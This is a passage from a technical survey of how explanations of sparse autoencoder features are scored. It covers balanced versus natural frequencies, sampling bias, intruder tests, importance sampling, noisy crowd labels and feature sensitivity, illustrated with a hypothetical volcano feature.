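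*SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. An explanation passes if the feature's mean activation is higher on the first five. This test is very easy to pass for a rare feature, because one firing is usually enough. Suppose the explanation of the volcano feature is "names of mountains", each of the five texts names one mountain, and half of the mountains are volcanoes. The explanation passes unless none of the five texts names a volcano, so it passes about 97% of the time. With "geographical names", where only one name in 11 is a volcano, it would pass 38% of the time.

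In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o receives a feature's top-activating contexts, describes the feature and rates it. This rating can show that the contexts have something in common, but not how often the same thing appears in text where the feature does not activate.

Some of these procedures also leave out the rarest features. *ScopeSAE* samples only from features that pass a minimum activation and a minimum number of contexts. The sets in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* need 27 firing contexts per feature from 2 million tokens, but a feature that fires on 0.001% of tokens fires only about 20 times in that many tokens. Even 10 million tokens may be too few for larger sets. In a Gemma 2 SAE with about 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of features in an average layer fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, including 15% that never fired. Their procedure needs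 140 firing examples, 40 to write the explanation and 100 to test it.

### A balanced set hides low precision

Suppose a judge uses an explanation to classify 100 firing and 100 silent texts, and gets 95% of each group right. Its accuracy is 95%. Now suppose that the feature fires in 0.01% of texts, and the judge classifies a million ordinary ones with the same error rates. It finds 95 of the 100 firing texts, but also picks 49,995 silent ones, so the precision is

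$$\frac{95}{95 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.2\%$$

The frequency in this calculation has to be the frequency among the items the judge classifies. A feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens can fire in up to 0.32% of 32-token texts, if no text contains two firings. At that frequency, the same judge has a precision of about 6%, which is much higher than 0.2% but still far lower than a score of 95% suggests.

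Some of the false positives may come from the judge's mistakes rather than from the explanation, but the balanced test has too few silent examples to show which. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on 100 silent texts, the true false-positive rate could still be about 3%. At a firing frequency of 0.01%, precision could then be as low as 0.3%. Showing that precision is at least 50% would take about 30,000 silent texts with no errors.

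The next table shows the scores that several explanations of the volcano feature would get if a judge applied them perfectly. The calculations assume that each text has 32 tokens and that the random texts mention no volcanoes. As before, "names of mountains" wrongly covers 0.01% of all tokens, and "geographical names" wrongly covers 0.1%.

| Explanation | Precision on ordinary tokens | 4 firing, 10 random | 100 firing, 100 silent | 12 firing, 2 random |
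|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of volcanoes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Names of Italian volcanoes | 100% | 85.7% | 75% | 57.1% |
| Names of mountains | 50% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.95% |
| Geographical names | 9% | 97.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Never fires | undefined | 71.4% | 50% | 14.3% |
| Fires in every text | 0.01% | 28.6% | 50% | 85.7% |

On all three mixtures, "Italian volcanoes", which is too narrow, scores far lower than "geographical names", which is much too broad. With equal numbers of texts where the feature fires and texts where it doesn't, accuracy estimates balanced accuracy, so it has the same weakness for rare features.

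The scores also aren't comparable across mixtures. In the *SAEBench* mixture, the explanation "never fires" scores 71.4%, so an explanation that scores 75% is barely better than a useless one. If 12 of the 14 texts contain firings, the explanation "fires in every text" scores 85.7%. Reports of automated interpretability scores therefore need to include the number of firing and silent examples and the scores of these two trivial explanations.

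Replacing accuracy with F1 wouldn't solve the problem, because F1 reflects only the false positives in the test set. About three of the 100 texts where the feature is inactive will fit "geographical names", so F1 will be about 0.98. On a million ordinary tokens, the same explanation has an F1 of 0.17.

Rarity could also affect comparisons between SAEs, because the test may get easier as features get rarer. In the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features, the mean firing frequency is 0.5%, so up to 15% of random 32-token texts could contain a firing, often a weak one that the judge has to recognise. In the SAE with about a million features, at most 0.3% of random texts could contain one, so the judge can safely call almost all of them silent. This may partly explain why Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores generally rise with the number of features, which they take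 as a sign that the features of larger SAEs are easier to interpret.

### Random negatives are rarely near misses

A text where the feature doesn't fire is most useful for testing an explanation if it resembles the texts where the feature does fire. For the volcano feature, a text about a non-volcanic mountain would show that "names of mountains" is too broad. Only about 0.3% of random 32-token texts mention such a mountain. A test with ten random texts has about a 3% chance of including one, and a test with 100 has a 27% chance. So in most tests, "names of mountains" and "names of volcanoes" get the same score.

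Paulo and colleagues describe a related problem with features that fire on a word only in certain contexts. Suppose a feature fires on "crater" in texts about the Moon, but not in texts about volcanoes or bombs. A test can distinguish "the word crater" from "craters on the Moon" only if it includes texts that contain the word but don't activate the feature. Random texts hardly ever contain the word, so both explanations would pass. The problem gets worse in larger SAEs, where features tend to be rarer and more specific.

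A feature for web addresses shows how large the effect can be. Its explanation mentions links with query parameters, the part of an address that requests specific data. The explanation scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. In fuzzing, the judge usually had to distinguish marked links from other marked text, which is easy. In simulation, it had to predict which parts of a link activate the feature, and the explanation helped little with that.

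One way to find near misses is to use texts that activate a similar feature, one whose decoder direction is close to that of the feature under test. Paulo and colleagues suggest this approach and cite earlier work in which many explanations failed to distinguish between similar features. However, a set of only near misses has the opposite bias. Near misses show what kinds of mistakes an explanation makes, but measuring precision also requires knowing how common those mistakes are in ordinary text. If the explanation "names of mountains" is wrong on every near miss, for example, there could still be either 100 or 10,000 such tokens in a million.

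### Top-and-random sampling

The same problem affects correlation scores. Bills and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Because simulation takes a lot of compute, they used only a few texts per neuron, some with the neuron's strongest activations and some chosen at random. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations on this sample. Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton and colleagues, used the same kind of sampling for SAE features, but with Spearman correlation.

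Oikarinen and colleagues tested this method with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Their extra-labels test doubles the number of labels for a concept by adding wrong ones. Pearson correlation passes this test at every firing frequency with uniform sampling, but fails it for rare units with top-and-random sampling.

The sample size explains nearly all of this. For a unit with firing frequency $g$, the test adds wrong labels to a share $g$ of all inputs. The correlation can change only if at least one of those inputs is in the sample. For the 25 random inputs, the chance of that is

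$$1 - (1-g)^{25}$$

The table compares this formula with the share of simulated tests in which the correlation fell by more than 0.001.

| Firing frequency | Chance of at least one wrong label among 25 random inputs | Tests in which the correlation fell |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

When a feature fires 0.01% of the time, the sample almost never contains any of the errors. No formula for comparing the two lists could detect them, because both lists are the same as before on the sampled inputs.

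The effect is smaller for real units, partly because many of them are less rare. When Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels, the correlation fell for 99.9% of units with uniform sampling but only 60.3% with top-and-random sampling. In the ranking experiment described earlier, top-and-random sampling also made it harder to pick the correct explanation from a list, lowering the average result for Pearson correlation from 0.877 to 0.661. The formula was the same with both sampling methods, so the difference comes from the choice of inputs.

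Huang and colleagues found signs of this problem in 2023, when they re-examined neuron explanations from the study by Bills and colleagues. Explanations with very high top-and-random correlations had relatively low F1 scores. To measure precision, Huang and colleagues generated new sentences that fit each explanation and checked whether the neuron fired. This showed that the "days of the week" neuron doesn't fire on "Thursday", a word that could easily be absent from a few random texts. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the two scores to the top-and-random sampling.

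They don't object to oversampling strong activations if the evaluator corrects for it when calculating the score. Without this correction, top-and-random correlation mostly measures recall.

### A small random sample may contain no firings

Random text alone would keep the natural proportions, but a small sample of it is even less informative. A sample of 200 random tokens has a 98% chance of containing no firings of the volcano feature. If it contains none, a judge that predicts "does not fire" for every token gets 100% accuracy, regardless of the explanation.

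Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature with two unrelated triggers, mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. If the test text mentions neither, an explanation that covers only Socrates gets a perfect score. Conversely, if a feature fires on nearly every token, the sample may contain no tokens where it is inactive, so the test can't reveal false positives.

Zhang and Wang raise this objection against yes/no tests in general and cite Paulo and colleagues as an example. It applies to any evaluation that draws a few hundred tokens at random and reports accuracy, but not to the test with 100 firing and 100 silent texts, which includes firings by design. Reporting F1 would at least signal a problem. When the sample has no firings, F1 is undefined (zero divided by zero) if the judge predicts none, and 0 if it predicts any.

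### Ranking examples by strength

To avoid samples without firings, Zhang and Wang developed a test called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). They sort inputs into low, middle and high groups based on the distribution of the feature's own activations. Each question shows the judge one input from each group, without the activation values. The judge uses the feature's explanation to rank the three inputs by predicted activation. The score is the share of questions with a completely correct order, so random guessing gets one in six, or about 17%.

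The name refers to how Zhang and Wang choose features. Dominance is a feature's average share of the total activation, and they sample features from every level of dominance to compare whole SAEs. Dominance does not affect the score of a single feature.

The ranking test was checked on 80 artificial features, each with a correct explanation and a wrong one that swapped the high and middle activations. The two explanations agreed on whether the feature fires and differed only on how strongly. The correct explanation scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features. It scored higher for 67 when the scoring method divided activations into fixed intervals up to the feature's maximum, and for at most 22 with yes/no scoring.

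This shows that the ranking test can detect errors in strength. Yes/no scores did badly, as expected, because the two explanations make identical yes/no predictions. The check also doesn't include explanations that are too broad, which are the main problem with balanced sets.

The boundaries between the groups matter a lot for rare features. If each group contained a third of all tokens, the high group would be useless for the volcano feature, because almost all of its tokens would have an activation of zero. If the groups contained only tokens on which the feature fires, the test would include no silent tokens and couldn't detect false positives. A useful test for a rare feature would need silent tokens in the low group and firings in the other two.

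Even then, some good explanations would get mediocre scores. Suppose the volcano feature always has the same value when it fires. With the explanation "names of volcanoes", the judge can always identify the low example but has to guess the order of the other two, so it gets the full order right only half the time. "Names of mountains" does equally well unless the low example mentions an ordinary mountain. The ranking test is therefore a poor measure of precision on ordinary text, where the feature is inactive on thousands of tokens for each one on which it fires.

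### Spotting the intruder

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a judge five short texts and no explanation of the feature. The feature fires in four, and the fifth is an intruder that activates other features but not this one. The judge has to find the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The four firing texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, with the firing tokens marked. The intruder has a similar number of random tokens marked.

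The two researchers did the test themselves for 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the firing texts were those with the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, while one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tended to score lower than the humans, but its scores put the features in a similar order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85.

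That is strong agreement, although the human judges also designed the test. The choice of model matters too, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time. The random marks could make the test too easy, because they may fall on words such as "of" and "the", which stand out among four texts with marks on related words.

In a variation, the feature fires in all five texts, but more strongly or weakly in one of them. If every feature had a single meaning and its strength carried no information, judges would do no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when it was among the weakest activations and the other four were among the strongest, but only about 13% of the time when the roles were reversed. This supports the idea behind the ranking test, that weak and strong firings often differ in meaning. It also suggests that weak firings have less in common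 with each other, which makes them harder to describe.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies intruder detection to Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. It divides features into three groups by firing frequency and tests each feature 24 to 54 times. A feature counts as interpretable only if the judge finds the intruder at least half the time. Even with 24 trials, random guessing would achieve this less than once in 1,000 cases. By a looser standard, the judge did better than chance on 61 of the 141 features tested, at the 5% significance level. The study had first looked at features that fire often, but hardly any were clearly interpretable.

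Intruder detection can reveal that a feature has several meanings if none of them is too rare. If a feature fires equally often for volcanoes and tax forms, the four firing texts will include both subjects seven times out of eight, and the intruder will be harder to spot. If tax forms account for 5% of firings, all four texts will be about volcanoes 81% of the time, and the second meaning will have little effect on the score.

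The test also can't show whether a description is too broad. Given four texts about volcanoes and a recipe, a judge can find the recipe by noticing that the others are about volcanoes, mountains or just nature. The test doesn't measure how often the feature fails to fire when its apparent concept is present, either. Suppose a large collection contains 10,000 texts about volcanoes and the feature fires in only 100 of them. The description "texts about volcanoes" would have a precision of 1%, but the four firing texts would still be about volcanoes, and the intruder would almost always be about something else.

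## How to estimate a score from few labels

To measure precision on ordinary text, an evaluator has to find out how often the concept appears where the feature does not fire. A computer can easily record activations on millions of tokens, but labelling the concept takes much more work because a person or a language model has to judge each token. When a feature is rare, almost all the tokens in a random sample have neither a firing nor the concept. Choosing the tokens more cleverly can avoid most of this labelling, as long as the calculation corrects for the choice.

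### How many labels a random sample needs

Even a random sample of 10,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no firing of the volcano feature.

A small sample can also miss false positives. If we test $n$ silent tokens and find no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the false-positive rate is below about $3/n$ (the rule of three). For 50 silent tokens, this limit is 6%. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a version of the detection test that uses 20 random silent texts per feature, which gives a limit of about 15%.

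This is why we need about 30,000 silent tokens without an error to show that an explanation of the volcano feature has a precision above one half. With one error, we need about 47,000.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a general formula for classifiers of rare classes, such as programs that match records across databases. The labels in their setting mark the true class. Here they mark the concept, so what they call recall is precision in the simulation framing. If the true precision is $P$, a share $c$ of tokens has the concept, and the evaluator labels $N$ random tokens, then

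$$\text{variance of the estimated precision} \approx \frac{P(1-P)}{N c}$$

Only the $Nc$ tokens with the concept contribute to the estimate of recall. For "names of mountains", $P$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.02%, so a standard error of 0.05 takes 500,000 labels. Precision takes far fewer labels, because the evaluator already knows which 100 tokens activate the feature and can label all of them.

### Sampling the useful tokens more often

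Importance sampling draws informative inputs more often and then gives each one less weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of drawing input $x$ in a uniform sample, and $q(x)$ the probability the evaluator actually uses. The average of any quantity $h$ over all inputs is then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right] \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

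If an input is ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a uniform sample, it counts for a tenth as much in the estimate. Top-and-random sampling leaves out this correction. The method works for any sampling distribution $q$ that gives every relevant input some chance of being drawn.

Stratified sampling is a simple relative of this method. The evaluator divides the inputs into groups, labels some from each, and weights each label by the size of its group divided by the number labelled. Suppose a keyword search or a small language model flags 1,000 of the silent tokens as possible names of mountains. An evaluator with 1,000 labels could test "names of mountains" like this:

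| Group | Tokens | Labelled | Mountains found | Weight | Estimated mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Silent, flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Silent, not flagged | 998,900 | 700 | 0 | 1,427 | 0 |

The estimates are 100 true positives and 100 false positives, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Without the weights, precision would be 100/120, or 83%.

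Recall has no sampling error here, because the evaluator labelled every firing. The number of mountains in the flagged group has a standard error of

$$1{,}000\,\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{200}\left(1-\frac{200}{1{,}000}\right)} \approx 19$$

The 95% range is therefore roughly 63 to 137 false positives, which corresponds to a precision of 42% to 61%. This estimate used 300 labels from the two groups, while a uniform sample would need half a million for similar accuracy.

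That range assumes that the last group contains no mountains, and 700 labels are far too few to show this. By the rule of three, the group could still contain up to 4,300 mountains, which would reduce precision to about 2%. If the evaluator had found one mountain there, its weight of 1,427 would have lowered the estimate to 6%. Ruling out more than 100 overlooked mountains would again take about 30,000 labels.

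The saving therefore depends on how rarely the cheap model misses the concept. You can partly check this with the labelled firings. If the model recognises 98 of the 100 volcanoes as mountains, it probably recognises most other mountains too, although it may do worse on obscure hills than on famous volcanoes.

### Estimating a correlation

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, apply importance sampling to Pearson correlation. Let $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ be the activation and the concept label of input $i$, each standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With weights $w_i = p(x_i)/q(x_i)$, the estimate is

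$$\hat\rho = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

The mean and standard deviation of the labels also have to come from the sample, so they need the same weights:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac1n\sum_i w_i c_i \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i w_i\,(c_i-\hat\mu_c)^2$$

If that mean and standard deviation were already known, the best sampling distribution would be

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$$

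To see why, let $h = \bar a\,\bar c$. The variance of the estimate depends on $q$ only through the average of $(hp/q)^2$. This average can't be smaller than the square of the average of $|h|p/q$, which is the same for every $q$. The two are equal, and the variance is smallest, when $|h|p/q$ is constant, meaning every draw contributes an amount of the same size.

The evaluator can't use $q^*$ directly, because it depends on the labels that the study is supposed to collect. Oikarinen and colleagues replace the labels with guesses from SigLIP, the image-and-text model. In a revised version of the study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, mix this distribution with uniform sampling:

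$$q = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}} + 0.2\,p$$

Since $q$ is never below $0.2\,p$, no weight can exceed 5, and a single surprising label can't have the effect of the 1,427-weight mountain.

This recipe can overestimate the correlation for very rare features. For the volcano feature and "names of mountains", $q^*$ would put 99.97% of draws on the firings and about one in 10,000 on ordinary mountains. A sample of 180 tokens would usually contain no ordinary mountain, so the estimated standard deviation of the labels would be too small and the estimated correlation would be close to 1 instead of the true 0.71. Drawing a fifth of the sample uniformly hardly helps, because 36 random tokens have less than a 1% chance of including an ordinary mountain.

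Marchant and Rubinstein's method deals with this by treating the metric as a function of several averages and minimising the variance of the result as a whole. By that criterion, about a quarter of the draws for the volcano feature should go to ordinary mountains. The method also updates the sampling distribution after each batch of labels, so it can recover from poor initial guesses. It matched or beat four alternatives, including uniform and stratified sampling, on six of seven evaluation tasks.

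### What the crowdsourcing experiments found

Oikarinen and colleagues tested their method on neurons from image networks, using Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as raters. Each worker saw an explanation and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept. At $0.004 per rating, having three workers label all 50,000 test images would cost $600 per explanation.

The original version of the paper checked its estimates on neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", by collecting nine ratings per image and comparing the results with correlations based on the dataset's own labels. The revised 2026 version repeated this on a larger scale and found that raters were less accurate and the savings were smaller, so its figures are more reliable.

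| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the check | 5 | 10 |
| Images per neuron | 300 | 600 |
| Share of ratings that were wrong | 13% | 23% |
| Saving from importance sampling | about 30 times | about 13 times |
| Saving from combining ratings better | about 5 times | about 3 times |
| Images and raters per explanation in the main study | 90 images, 2 raters | 180 images, 3 raters |
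| Cost for 1,000 explanations | $720 instead of $108,000 | $2,160 instead of about $90,000 |
| Expected error of a correlation | about 12% | about 20% |

The benefit of guided sampling depends heavily on whether SigLIP can recognise the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* groups 2,048 neurons by SigLIP's AUC for detecting their concepts. The table shows the average relative error of the correlation estimated from 180 images with perfect labels.

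| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 68% | 9% |

Without a guide model, sampling images in proportion to the squared standardised activation is still much better than uniform sampling on these neurons. This may not carry over to SAE features, which neither version tested. For the volcano feature, this rule would select almost only firings, apart from any uniform draws, so the sample would contain very little information about precision.

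### When wrong labels outnumber right ones

An error rate of 13% is much higher than the frequency of most concepts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain the concept, and each rater independently mislabels 13% of images, whether or not they contain it. A single rater correctly marks 87 of the 100, but also marks 1,287 of the other 9,900.

Taking the majority vote of three raters reduces the error rate to 4.6%, which still leaves 458 false positives and 95 true ones. Under the same assumptions, it takes seven raters for true positives to outnumber false ones. With the 23% error rate from 2026, even nine raters aren't enough.

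Bayes' rule combines the votes with the prior probability that the concept is present. If $\pi$ is the prior, $\eta$ the error rate, and $k$ of $m$ raters say yes, then

$$P(\text{present}\mid k) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With a prior of 1% and an error rate of 13%, three yes votes out of three give

$$\frac{0.01\times0.87^3}{0.01\times0.87^3 + 0.99\times0.13^3} \approx 75\%$$

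Two yes votes out of three give only a 6% probability that the correct label is yes, but majority voting counts them as a definite yes. With an error rate of 23%, even three yes votes raise the probability to only 27%.

Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 100 images with the concept, so the explanation is perfect and its true correlation is 1. The next table shows the correlation an evaluator would measure if raters labelled all 10,000 images.

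| Labelling rule | True positives | False positives | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 87 | 1,287 | 0.21 |
| Majority of three | 95 | 458 | 0.39 |
| Yes only if all three agree | 66 | 22 | 0.70 |
| Bayes with a 1% prior | graded labels | graded labels | 0.71 |

Requiring all three raters to agree works almost as well as Bayes' rule, and it takes about 11,600 ratings instead of 30,000. The second rater needs to see only the images that the first marked, and the third only those that the first two both marked.

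In the 2025 version, Bayes' rule with a flat 1% prior did little better than majority voting, possibly because a majority of two raters already requires both to agree. Most of the improvement came from giving each image its own prior, based on SigLIP's guess. An individual prior also suits importance sampling, since the concept is much more common among the sampled images than in the whole dataset.

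However, a prior from a model can favour explanations that agree with the model. The best method in the main study, Linear Explanations, uses SigLIP's labels to choose its explanations. For one of the two networks, its average correlation was 0.245, against 0.157 for the older CLIP-Dissect. With a flat prior, the averages were 0.102 and 0.093, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The human ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that Linear Explanations is better than CLIP-Dissect on that network.

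Whether to use human ratings depends on the budget. According to the supplement, SigLIP alone is about as accurate as SigLIP's prior combined with 100 human ratings per explanation, or 800 human ratings without the prior. Combining the prior with human ratings is best for budgets between 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone are best above that.

The formula also assumes that raters make independent mistakes and that every image is equally difficult. But raters often disagree because an image or explanation is ambiguous. One explanation in the study was "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could apply. Agreement among crowd workers in the 2026 check was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on images for the same neurons. Letting the error rate vary from image to image made the estimates slightly worse, possibly because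 nine ratings are too few to distinguish a difficult image from one that raters got wrong by chance.

### Do language-model judges have the same problem?

Language models can be more careful than crowd workers, but when a concept is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false positives than true ones. For example, if a model labels tokens from ordinary text for "names of volcanoes", its error rate must be below about 0.01% for true positives to outnumber false ones.

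A real judge will make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. It will probably almost never label a word in a recipe as a volcano, but it may often mislabel other mountains or a restaurant called Vesuvius. Evaluators should therefore measure its false-positive rate on both ordinary text and near misses, and separately measure the share of volcanoes it misses.

Asking the same model several times is also less useful than asking several people. If 0.01% of tokens name volcanoes and three judges make independent mistakes on 1% of tokens, three yes votes mean a 99% chance that the token names a volcano. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the chance is only 1%, because the second and third votes add no information. Different models or differently worded questions may help, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

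Another option is to subtract the expected number of errors from the total. If a labeller with error rate $\eta$ marks a share $s$ of inputs, the estimated share with the concept is $(s-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$. In the example with 10,000 images, one rater marks 13.74%, and the formula correctly returns 1%. But if the evaluator estimates the error rate at 12% instead of 13%, the formula returns 2.3%. The correction therefore requires a very precise estimate of the error rate when the concept is rare.

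Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to build test sentences for neuron explanations, and found over 95% of them valid when they checked by hand. Most mistakes involved spelling, which is hard for the model because its input is tokens, not letters, so they used a simple program for explanations about spelling. That accuracy is fine for a test set in which the concept is common. But for a rare concept such as volcanoes, if the same model wrongly labelled even 1% of ordinary tokens as examples, most of its positive labels would be wrong.

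### Precision from generated text, recall from real text

An evaluator can have a language model write sentences about a concept, such as mountains, instead of searching a million tokens of real text for it. This produces plenty of examples with almost no effort. But many studies then treat all the real text as if it didn't contain the concept, even though some of it does.

Suppose an evaluator testing "names of mountains" generates 200 sentences, half of them about volcanoes, and adds the million ordinary tokens as negatives. The feature fires in 100 of the generated sentences. It also fires on 100 volcano names in the ordinary tokens, and these count as false positives. The measured recall is 50%, although every firing is on a mountain.

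In their study of metrics, Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these missing labels are the same kind of error as in their missing-labels test. Studies with generated inputs therefore tend to use reversed AUC or mean activation difference. Scores on these metrics barely change when labels are missing, even if they are missing because the explanation is too narrow.

The alternative is to measure each ratio on examples that are easy to collect. Precision needs examples of the concept, which a model can generate, while recall needs firings, which a search of real text can find. Only those firings need labels. Huang and colleagues did this for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had top-and-random correlations of at least 0.8. For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and used each in a sentence. For recall, they searched a large corpus for text that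 activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the explanation.

Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50, and average F1 was 0.56. Among these neurons, the correlation between F1 and the original score was only −0.1. All of them had high original scores that differed little, so the weak correlation doesn't mean the original score is worthless.

Huang and colleagues show the advantage of generated text with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". Random texts rarely mention 2001, but half of the generated sentences do, so the explanation's precision of 0.5 is easy to see.

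Precision on generated sentences can differ from precision on ordinary text. If a model lists 20 mountains and five are volcanoes, the volcano feature gets a precision of 25%, even though half of the mountain names in the million tokens are volcanoes. Weighting each name by how often it occurs in ordinary text would correct for this, but only for names on the list. Estimates from 20 sentences are also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.11 for a single explanation at a precision of 0.64. A feature may also respond differently to generated sentences because they are shorter or more explicit than real ones.

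Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest having a second model label every input, real and generated, instead of relying on the prompts. This removes the missing-label problem, but the model has to label a large amount of text that doesn't contain the concept, and even a very low error rate on that text produces more false positives than true positives.

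## Whether a feature fires whenever its concept appears

If an SAE feature is explained as representing mountains but does not fire on a generated sentence about a mountain, the explanation may be too broad, or the feature may be missing a case it should detect. Similarly, a feature can fire rarely because its concept is rare, or because it fires on only a few of the inputs that contain the concept.

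Let $c$ be the share of tokens that contain the concept, and $s$ the share of those tokens on which the feature fires. This second number is the feature's sensitivity, which is precision in the simulation framing and recall in papers that treat the feature as a classifier. If $p$ is the firing frequency and $r$ is the share of firings that contain the concept, then $cs$ and $pr$ both measure the tokens that have the concept and a firing, so

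$$p = \frac{c\,s}{r}$$

The volcano feature fires on all 100 volcano names in a million tokens. Suppose another feature fires on 100 of the 1,000 river names in the same text.

| | Volcano feature | River feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the concept | 100 | 1,000 |
| Firings | 100 | 100 |
| Firings that have the concept | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 10% |

Someone who reads only the examples where a feature fires sees 100 clean examples for each feature. The 900 mentions of rivers that were missed are among the 999,900 tokens this person doesn't read.

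### Searching real text for missed cases

Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024), in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, looked for text where four well-known features from *Scaling Monosemanticity* didn't fire even though their concepts appeared. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rate how relevant each feature's concept was, from 0 to 10. This method found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature.

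The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, failed to fire on most snippets that contained their concept. One missed snippet describes how scar tissue stops axons from growing in the central nervous system. Claude gave it 10 out of 10 for neuroscience, but the brain sciences feature didn't fire on any of its tokens.

These misses could result from imprecise descriptions. "Brain sciences" is a loose label, and the feature may track something narrower that nobody has described. Turner and colleagues found another feature that tends to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature does not, so several features may each cover part of the topic.

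Tests that generate text from an explanation have the same ambiguity. *SAGE* (2025), which uses language models to explain SAE features, has a model write sentences from the explanation alone. A sentence succeeds if it activates the feature at more than half of the highest activation in the feature's ten strongest examples. A failure may mean that the explanation is wrong, that the feature did not fire on a clear case, or that it fired too weakly to pass.

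### A test that needs no explanation

Tian and colleagues test each feature without using an explanation of it. They collect 15 examples of the feature firing in 2 million tokens of text, each with ten tokens of context on either side. Ten are the strongest activations, and the other five are sampled with a preference for strong ones. GPT-4.1-mini reads the 15 examples, with the firing tokens marked, and writes ten new texts that should activate the feature. They prompt the model to keep what the examples have in common and vary only what differs between them. The sensitivity score is the fraction of the ten texts on which the feature fires.

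In early trials they also gave the model an automatically written description of the feature. This made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

The test depends on the generated texts being good imitations, so human annotators compared 102 texts with real examples of the feature's firings, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the real examples and only one "unrelated". They also rated 83% of the 24 texts that did activate the feature "indistinguishable", a difference well within chance for samples this small. They rated all 16 texts written for some other feature as weakly related or unrelated.

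This is good evidence that most of the misses are real, at least for features with high automated interpretability scores, the only ones checked. A feature could still depend on a distinction that neither the annotators nor GPT-4.1-mini detected in a few short examples. Some failures also come from how the model writes. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens precede the one that should activate the feature, and these texts fail more often.

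### Clear features that miss many cases

Tian and colleagues applied the test to the Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features and an L0 of 107. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

With only ten texts per feature, a few features would score low by chance. A feature that fires on 80% of suitable texts has a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. If all 1,347 features were like that, about 44 would score 0.5 or less, so some of the 82 that did may be more reliable than their scores indicate. But hardly any would score 0.2 or less, so chance can't explain the 23 that did. Eight features never fired on their generated texts, although the missing context may be the reason in three of those cases.

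Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity. Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for SAEs with about a million. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of firing frequencies.

Within the million-feature SAE, sensitivity had almost no correlation with firing frequency (−0.06), with rarer features very slightly more sensitive. This seems reassuring only for the rare features that the study kept.

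### Which features the study left out

The test excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or those that fire on less than about 0.00075% of tokens. With about 200 firings, the volcano feature would easily meet the cutoff.

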